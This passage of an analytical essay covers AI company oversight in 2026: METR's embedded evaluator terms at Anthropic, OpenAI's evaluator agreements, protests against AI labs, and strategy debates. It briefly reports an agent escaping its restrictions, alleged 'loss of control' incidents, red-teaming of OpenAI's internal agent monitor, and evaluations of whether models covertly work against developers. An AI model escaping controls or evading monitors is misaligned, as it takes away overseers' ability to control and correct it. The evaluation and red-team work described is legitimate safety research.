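| Center for AI Safety | High: Altman supported its statement | High: it parted with Sherman | Low: it has no protest membership | Low: it has no protests to call off |
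| Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation | Medium: they work with legislators, but companies often oppose their bills | High: they lobby | Medium: they share some of the protesters' aims | Low: they can drop a bill but not a protest |
| Future of Life Institute | Medium: OpenAI answers its surveys | Medium: its letter inspired PauseAI | Medium: it asked for a pause first | Low: it does not direct the protest groups |
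| ControlAI | Medium: British politicians signed its statement | High: it holds no demonstrations | Medium: it shares the protesters' main worry | Low: it does not direct the protest groups |
| PauseAI | Low to medium: it is lawful but pickets companies | Medium: it refuses to work with Stop AI, whose founders came from its own circle | High: it organises protests | Medium: it can end its own protests but not Stop AI's |
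| State institutes | High: they belong to governments | High: they answer to ministers | Low: they speak for the state | Low: they have no protests to call off |

No candidate does well on every criterion. The groups that companies find easiest to deal with have no followers, and companies find it hardest to invite in the group with the most.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

METR started with much weaker arrangements than it has now. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, written before the embedded evaluator schemes, describes informal trials of pre-release testing, for which companies gave METR some non-public access and free compute. METR already wanted formal arrangements with guaranteed access.

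After Amodei and Altman promised such access in September 2026, the hardest question was who would control publication. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A source told Reuters that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

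Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute them publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

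METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is creating three levels:

1. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is at this level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
2. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge in public.
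3. Those at the highest level have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared this access to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison flatters Anthropic because, unlike a bank, it chose its overseer, and METR can only publish, while a regulator can order a bank to change what it does.

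Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it. METR meets the financial part of this standard fairly well. Donors fund it, and METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It accepts no payment for evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access and free use of their models. METR also uses these for its own research and engineering, according to its *Featured Research*. It depends on the companies mainly for access, because it could manage without any one company's free computing but could not assess a company that shut it out.

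### What Anthropic redacted

METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models shows how much the publication terms matter. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. McCandlish explained in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced that the study was separate from the embedded evaluator scheme and began earlier.

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the content.

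METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers cannot tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusions from it.

The terms for the embedded team are better as written. UA.News lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture among the categories that Anthropic can remove. It is unclear whether these categories would have covered most of the evidence in the earlier study. A better test of the terms will come when the team wants to publish something that would both embarrass Anthropic and help a rival.

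METR's staff have at least shown they will contradict the company in public, as they did over its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was blunter than the official review. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" already seemed to have been passed, based on her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy.

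### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that the company's own tests missed. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

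Apollo published its terms in some detail, which makes them the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims about selected models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything that is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
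| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff only, though Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | METR's own assessments, with no company veto | Two reports, including questions Apollo could not assess |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions |

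OpenAI has agreed not to withhold or redact information just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Information from conversations with employees is more restricted. Apollo can publish it only after establishing it independently or getting formal confirmation from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

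Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. But he argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company is retreating from it. He hopes the pilot will lead to something stronger.

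Other critics made the same complaint. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with other employees who approach it. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

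Mowshowitz is right about the pledge, because someone who needs permission to talk to most of the staff doesn't have anything close to an employee's access. But outsiders could still learn a great deal through the agreements. METR will set its own priorities within the training run it is examining, and that run is probably one of the most important things at OpenAI for an outsider to see.

Goodfire fits least well among the evaluators. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but it still has some reason to stay friendly with a possible buyer.

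Accounts differ on how much pressure OpenAI was under. Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing it to do anything. ITPro describes the company as responding to political pressure, and notes that California sued it the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit probably came too late to explain agreements that the company had been negotiating since at least October. Still, OpenAI had admitted to a series of accidents and signed the accord, and Anthropic had moved first. OpenAI therefore had strong reasons to offer something, although no law specified how much.

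### Access without followers

The people who know most about what happens inside AI companies can tell protesters very little of it. METR sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality, under a policy that covers non-public access, relationships with companies, policy work and funding (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). If protesters asked METR's staff whether Anthropic was about to begin a training run, the staff might know but be unable to say.

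Companies have some reason to insist on this. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but companies may still consider the incidents when deciding how much to share with it.

An evaluator that passed secrets to campaigners would lose its access, and a campaign group that accepted an evaluator's confidentiality rules could no longer tell its members everything it knew. Greenpeace came closer to combining the two roles when it monitored a paper supplier for Staples, because its history of confrontation led other environmentalists to take its approval seriously. No AI organisation has a comparable combination of access and standing.

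Another drawback of evaluators as partners is that they cannot honestly promise relief from pressure, which is what a target usually hopes to get from a deal with moderates. METR published its finding about Anthropic's acceleration two weeks before the company's stock market listing, and news coverage contrasted the finding with Amodei's calls to slow down. By letting METR in, Anthropic had increased some of the pressure on itself. Yet if METR could publish only reassuring findings, its reassurance would be worthless. Companies therefore have a reason to admit evaluators but limit what they can examine and publish, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

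### Ending the pressure or offering a policy

Much of the pressure on AI companies in 2026 came from accidents, lawsuits, legislators and the companies' own employees, and no organisation directs all of these. PauseAI, for example, could not stop California's lawsuit by cancelling its planned demonstrations. If a partner had to be able to end the pressure, the companies would have nobody to deal with.

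Requiring a partner to be able to call off a campaign is too strict, since McDonald's made its deal with a group that could not call off the local one. A partner for an AI company needs a credible policy, one that would satisfy many of the critics, that outsiders could check and that the company could survive adopting.

Embedded evaluation meets only some of these requirements. Companies give up relatively little by allowing it, and it satisfies people whose main complaint is secrecy, but it does much less for people who want AI development to slow down. According to Reuters, the companies promote outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing it. A company that offered evaluators to protesters who want a pause would need a partner who could persuade them to accept less than they asked for, and evaluators have no standing to do that.

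Evaluators might be more useful for making a joint slowdown possible. A company willing to pause only if its rivals do needs assurance that they have paused, and evaluators could provide it. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could confirm to each that the other had halted a training run without revealing technical secrets, which no campaign group could do. These arrangements would first have to expand a great deal. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single run, and a company could evade a check on one run by starting another. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers would also need an evaluator they trusted.

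Governments can require companies to admit inspectors, but legislators need a bill and people who can explain it. In 2024 Encode and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Encode then co-sponsored the narrower law that California passed in 2025. As Earl Grey did in 1832, a policy group with a finished bill gives politicians a concession to make when they want to be seen acting, though the bill still needs a majority.

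Evaluators can help governments too. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September about the attack on Hugging Face and similar risks across the industry. A legislator could combine METR's evidence with Encode's bill and testing by a state institute. A government can therefore get the four properties of a good partner from several organisations. A company under pressure could also deal with several groups, but would find it harder to get protesters to accept an evaluator's word on a policy that somebody else had negotiated.

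### The case for working as a moderate

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems that might turn against their developers. In a 2025 essay, he defended working as a moderate, by which he meant looking for fairly cheap safety measures that AI companies might adopt. He used "radicals" for people who call for costly restrictions on AI development. He accepted that working with companies could make moderates too friendly to them.

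Shlegeris mainly argued that each role affects how a person thinks. Moderates have to persuade people who know a lot about AI companies and will notice mistakes, so they have to learn the details, such as how internal politics affects safety work at different companies. Radicals often address a public that cannot check what they say. He thought many radicals treated the companies as faceless villains and had little reason to learn more.

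In one example of this approach, an employee of his organisation and one from METR spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents internally, and found several new weaknesses. METR published a report in October 2026. OpenAI can fix weaknesses like these without slowing down, so it had little reason to refuse the help.

Some readers of the essay objected to its picture of radicals. One called it close to a straw man and guessed that most thoughtful radicals saw the companies much as Shlegeris did. A PauseAI volunteer who had worked in machine learning gave the example of a campaign over Google DeepMind's testing commitments, in which the organisers had considered how the company's staff would feel. The volunteer admitted that radicals struggle to have real conversations with people at the leading companies and called this a trade-off, but also thought that a radical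 flank prepares an audience for moderates, so the two approaches need not compete.

These replies are persuasive about individuals, but they answer less of Shlegeris's point about incentives, because a careful radical still gets less correction from insiders than a moderate who talks to them every week. The essay, though, is mainly about who is likely to understand the companies. A moderate can understand a company perfectly and still win only what it was already willing to give. As another reader remarked, it was still an open question whether change comes from persuading experts or from mobilising the public.

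Critics who keep more distance from the companies accuse the moderates of being co-opted. ControlAI devotes more than 500 words of its published strategy to criticising Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, the main funder of AI safety work. A Stop AI protester interrupted an effective altruism conference to call a speaker a murderer. The speaker chaired the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board.

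The accusation has some basis in personal and financial ties. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million in grants that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2022. One of Open Philanthropy's chief executives at the time was married to Anthropic's president. These ties help explain why a protester might not accept METR's word that a company is safe. They do not show that anyone softened a finding, and METR's November reports are evidence that it did not.

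Whether embedded evaluation counts as co-optation depends on which group's demand is considered. METR had asked for formal access before the accidents of 2026, and Anthropic gave it recognition and most of that access, which is close to what Gamson called a full response. PauseAI asked for a pause and got neither that nor recognition. If Anthropic or OpenAI began citing its evaluators as a reason not to slow down, METR's gain would work against PauseAI's demand.

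METR's only way to resist being used like this is to leave and say why. It would lose the access it spent years trying to get, but its donors have given it enough money to survive.

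## Protests against AI companies and what followed them

Most people who protest outside AI companies have no access to lose. Since 2025 they have blocked doors, marched, occupied a lobby and gone on hunger strike. In 2026 those companies paused some training and let evaluators in, but there is little evidence that the protests caused this.

### From a blockade to a second hunger strike

| Date | Target | Protesters | Tactic | Demand | Response |
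|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Not reported | Blocked the doors | Stop developing AI | Arrests, and later a jail term |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, San Francisco | 1 | Hunger strike, 30 days | Stop immediately | No reply |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | At least 1 | Hunger strike, about a week | A step its chief executive might agree to within weeks | No public reply |
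| 28 February 2026 | OpenAI, Google and Meta, London | Over 300 | March | Chief executives publicly back a pause | No concession reported |
| March 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, San Francisco | Nearly 200 | March | Chief executives commit to a conditional pause | No concession reported |
| 11 July 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, San Francisco | Hundreds | March | End the AI race | No concession reported |
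| 10 August 2026 | OpenAI, Washington | Over 30 | Occupied the lobby for two hours | Politicians should "Dump Big Tech" | 13 arrests |
| 17 September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and City Hall, San Francisco | Dozens | March | A pause, a treaty and a local state of emergency | No concession reported |
| 20 October 2026 | Congress, with a rally at OpenAI | About two dozen at OpenAI | Walkout in 50 cities and campuses | Freeze AI until there are rules | No concession reported |
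| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Over 100 | Rally, blocked doors | Ban recursive self-improvement | Four arrests |
| From 23 November 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | 1, joined by others | Hunger strike | Any one of eight conditions | Still under way on 2 December |

The blockade was carried out by Stop AI, which Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner founded after they split from PauseAI. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Holly Elmore, who runs the separate American group PauseAI US, saying that she had kicked the two men out. *'Regain Your Humanity'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes Wynd Kaufmyn, who went to jail in August 2026 for locking OpenAI's doors, as the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. This presumably means the first person sentenced to jail, because Reichstadter had already spent time in the county jail in December 2025 for allegedly ignoring a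 judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

The two hunger strikes of 2025 made very different demands. Reichstadter told Anthropic to stop its work immediately. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, told Dazed that he had looked for something DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, "might actually do", and he later wrote that a close colleague had passed Hassabis his letter. According to Morgan's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), neither company responded. Asking for less was evidently not enough to get an answer, though this is evidence from only one company over one month.

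In 2026 Trazzi helped to organise Stop the AI Race, which campaigned for a conditional pause. Companies caught in a race can accept that demand more easily than a demand to stop alone. PauseAI (2026), one of the organisers of the London march, reported more than 300 marchers and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reported nearly 200 people in San Francisco the next month. The July march there was probably bigger, since Hunter (2026) reported hundreds in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*.

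Several later protests were about other issues. The students who occupied the lobby of OpenAI's Washington office building held signs accusing the company of buying a senator. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, reports that the climate group Sunrise Movement organised the occupation with QuitGPT, an anti-AI group, and that one student spoke of jobs and clean drinking water. Irreplaceable, the nonprofit behind the October walkout, had founders from climate groups, civil rights organisations and national unions. KQED reports that the nonprofit wanted federal legislation.

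Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November drew separate protests in San Francisco and New York. More than 100 people protested in San Francisco, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Police arrested four people who were blocking the doors, at the request of the building's owner (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). In New York, police arrested at least four people at the Nasdaq building. Protesters there objected to the risk to ordinary people's pensions if AI shares collapse and to the military's use of Claude (Wilkins, 2026, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*).

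Four days later, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) lists demands that Anthropic end recursive self-improvement, stop training AI and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he would end the strike if any one of eight conditions was met. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that he was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day.

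Callender expected to win through bad publicity. He told Tom's Hardware (*Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*) that it would look bad for Anthropic if he had to go more than 40 days, and that he planned to target OpenAI next. Some critics in the AI safety community argue that hunger strikes work best against a target with a duty of care, such as a prison. Anthropic has no such duty to Callender, so the strike puts little pressure on it unless the public blames the company for what happens to him.

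### Did the concessions follow the protests?

The companies made several moves towards caution in the second half of 2026, and each came within a month of a protest against the same company:

| Company's step | Last protest at that company | Gap | Likelier cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic endorse the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, late July | 11 July march | About 17 days | Their own staff wrote and signed it |
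| OpenAI pauses some training, August | 10 August occupation | About a week | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI pauses more widely, September | 17 September march | About a week | An agent that escaped its restrictions on 20 September |
| Anthropic announces METR's terms, 15 October | 17 September march | 28 days | Amodei's promise of 12 September |
| OpenAI announces four evaluators, 16 November | 20 October rally | 27 days | Altman's September pledge and the White House accord |
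| Anthropic announces a training delay, 30 November | Hunger strike from 23 November | 7 days | A decision it had made by October |

The short gaps between the protests and OpenAI's announcements are very weak evidence that the protests had an effect. Between 11 July and 20 October, OpenAI never went more than 38 days without one of these protests, so almost any announcement would have come soon after one. Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay on the eighth day of Callender's strike, but the company's prospectus had mentioned a delay a month before the strike began.

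The company offer closest to the protesters' demands came in June, about three months after the San Francisco march, when Anthropic said it would join a coordinated slowdown if its rivals verifiably did. The marchers had wanted a similar promise about pausing, which Amodei still opposed in November. Most of the companies' other steps were responses to accidents or arrangements for outside scrutiny, which few protesters had made their main demand.

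### Did decision makers mention them?

The companies cited accidents, security standards and the dangers of their newest models as reasons for their pauses, and none credited protesters. This is only weak evidence that the protests had no effect, because a company that credits a protest encourages more of them. Microsoft had the same reason not to credit its employees' sit-ins.

Private records, such as the White House memos on the nuclear freeze or Northern Ireland's cabinet minutes, would be much better evidence. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has published comparable records of what executives said about the protesters outside their offices.

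### Did the companies with more protests concede more?

At first sight, the companies that faced the most protests seem to have made the most concessions. Of the protests in the first table, seven targeted OpenAI, six Anthropic, three Google, and one each Meta and xAI. Nearly all the pauses and evaluator agreements of 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

But the same two companies had the most publicised accidents and the most signatures on the July letter. Protesters also choose their targets, as the Clearinghouse chose McDonald's, and may prefer companies whose leaders already admit the danger. Trazzi told reporters at the March protest that the laboratories' chief executives say the risk is real. Five companies are too few to separate the effect of the protests from the effects of whatever led protesters to target a company.

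Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which protesters had mostly left alone, also supported the wording of Amodei's September essay. If protest had been the main reason for supporting a slowdown, support should have been more concentrated among the companies that protesters usually targeted.

### Would something else explain them as well?

Accidents explain the training pauses better than protests do. OpenAI restarted its largest training run in late August after tightening its controls, even though the protests continued. A company pausing to satisfy protesters would probably have told them so or offered to negotiate an end to the protests.

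Staff influence explains the endorsement of the July letter and probably contributed to the September essays and pledges. Employees also seem to have influenced the protesters. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* reports that protesters at the September march urged other employees to leave, and Coxon had already resigned by then. Pressure from legislators and prosecutors helps explain OpenAI's interest in evaluators. Investor pressure is a poor explanation for most of these steps, given the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus.

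The protests could still have mattered indirectly. News coverage of a march may worry an employee, who then signs a letter. The October walkout may have made voters more likely to care about AI in November, or they may have joined it because they already cared. There is no public evidence that donors gave to METR or other evaluators because Stop AI alarmed them, the kind of effect Haines looked for in civil rights fundraising. Testing these possibilities would take surveys before and after each protest, donors' records or interviews with executives, and ideally a comparison with similar cities or companies that had no protest.

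Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads in support of home insulation, is a precedent for protests having an indirect effect. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the public disliked the tactic and the group thought it had failed. But Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, credits it with drawing so much attention to insulation that more moderate groups won policy changes. The same attention might achieve less with AI companies, because insulating homes costs a government money but doesn't put it behind a rival.

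### Threats, an attack and the cost to moderates

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner, the Stop AI founder, was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. Goldman reports that Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

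On 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and arson. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July a judge was still setting the date of his preliminary hearing.

The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that he wrote in December that it was "time to actually act", and that a moderator then warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

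There is no sign that the attack won anything for anyone. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* quotes Altman as saying that fear of AI "is justified" but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He acknowledged the worry but did not offer to change anything in response.

PauseAI suffered some of the consequences of the attack. Elmore was flying to Washington for a lawful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when it happened, and then had to spend much of her time answering questions about a man she had never worked with. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, argued that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping lawful groups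 together with violent ones, and said that ignoring their concerns could feed extremism.

Stop AI also tried to distance itself, announcing in April that it had removed both its founders in 2025. Seven months later Reichstadter was among the four people arrested at Anthropic, and *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) identified him as a Stop AI co-founder. Outsiders may go on associating a group with someone it has expelled.

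Evidence that moderates lost access is harder to find. The evaluators got more access to companies in the autumn than ever before. PauseAI's protests had not cut it off from politicians either. PauseAI UK describes a conference whose speakers included Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act. This shows only that lawful protest is compatible with access. It is not known whether any official quietly cancelled a meeting after the attack in April.

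Security tightened, at least temporarily. OpenAI locked down its offices in 2025, and police formed a line across Anthropic's front door on the day the company listed. Neither measure restricted evaluators, whose staff were working inside. The damage seems to have fallen mainly on groups that superficially resemble Stop AI, and much less on organisations that run no protests.

### The argument over building a movement

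Elmore argued for public advocacy in a 2023 essay. She thought the AI safety community relied too heavily on working inside companies and governments, and needed outsiders to pressure them. Her model was the animal welfare movement, where the Humane League publicly criticised the meat producer Tyson Foods while the Good Food Institute welcomed Tyson's investment in alternatives to conventional meat. She suggested that AI companies under enough pressure from the public and the government might beg evaluators to check their work in order to relieve it.

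That prediction looks fairly good three years later. Companies have let in outside evaluators, including METR, which grew out of the organisation Elmore used as her example. But most of the pressure came from accidents, staff and politicians, so this supports her view of how companies respond to pressure more than her view that protest is a good way to apply it.

Elmore's strategy addresses capacity by asking governments to impose a global pause on every company, though the American government would still need China to agree. It addresses willingness by putting voter pressure on politicians. PauseAI reports that a member of the European Parliament said she agreed with the group but could not act without public support, though this account comes from an appeal for funding. The strategy also has moderate partners available. It is weakest on relief, because people who want an indefinite global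 pause have little reason to stop protesting when a company gives METR access.

The movement's leaders disagree about whom to pressure. Future Humanism quotes Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, saying that he does not think pressure on companies will ever work. On that view, politicians are the real audience for a march past company offices. Trazzi told Transformer that the way to pressure a company is to come every day and be "actually annoying". If Fournes is right, what Congress does next year is a better measure of the protests' success than whether companies make concessions.

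Leicht argued against building a movement at all, mainly because he worries about guilt by association. He accepts research suggesting that radicals can help moderates if the public sees the two as clearly distinct, but he doubts that it can when the same donors fund both. The donors do overlap, since the Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder. He also thinks politicians will stop treating public concern as genuine if they learn that funders organised it. He thinks the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws partly because opposition to it looked spontaneous.

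Leicht also objected that useful AI policies change as the technology does, while supporters tend to see a changed demand as a betrayal. A campaign to pause AI development at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would make no sense today. AI campaigners also have no comparable measure to that of road safety campaigners, who can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits, so they can't tell whether the danger is falling. He expected broader complaints about technology companies to take over the movement.

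The 2026 protests partly support the last prediction. Protesters raised concerns about water, jobs, pensions and money in politics as well as extinction. Fournes sees this as a strength, and Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* quotes him telling the London marchers that people with very different concerns had all come to the same conclusion, to "slow down". But a government could satisfy many of the marchers, and many of the November voters, without slowing AI development.

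Leicht's argument mainly concerns the partner and relief premises. He argues that association with radicals would make moderates less acceptable, and that a movement unable to change its demands would find it hard to accept a settlement. So far the evidence supports him better on PauseAI, which did suffer by association, than on expert groups, which do not appear to have lost influence, perhaps because the protests are still small. He prefers narrow organisations such as Encode, which work on specific laws and can claim to represent specific people. Such organisations would give legislators better partners but would not by themselves make an unwilling president sign a bill.

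Some activists have argued more simply that radical tactics add little when companies and governments already say they want rules. A target that is willing to concede needs no more pressure, and the remaining problem is whether it is able to concede. Trazzi himself said at the September march that industry leaders had asked the American government to regulate AI and been rebuffed. By that account, protesters should be at the White House, because blocking Anthropic's doors cannot remove the disadvantage of slowing down alone.

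However, the argument depends on the companies meaning what they say, and Anthropic's weak draft bill is a reason to doubt that they do. Radicals might help by making it embarrassing for a company not to act on a promise. This would work best with a demand the company could meet by itself, so that it could not use its rivals as an excuse for refusing.

Callender made one such demand when he called on Anthropic to warn its users that AI might kill everyone. The company might lose some customers by doing so, but it would not have to stop any research or wait for anyone else. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". On the tenth day of his strike, it had not agreed to warn its users in the terms he wanted.
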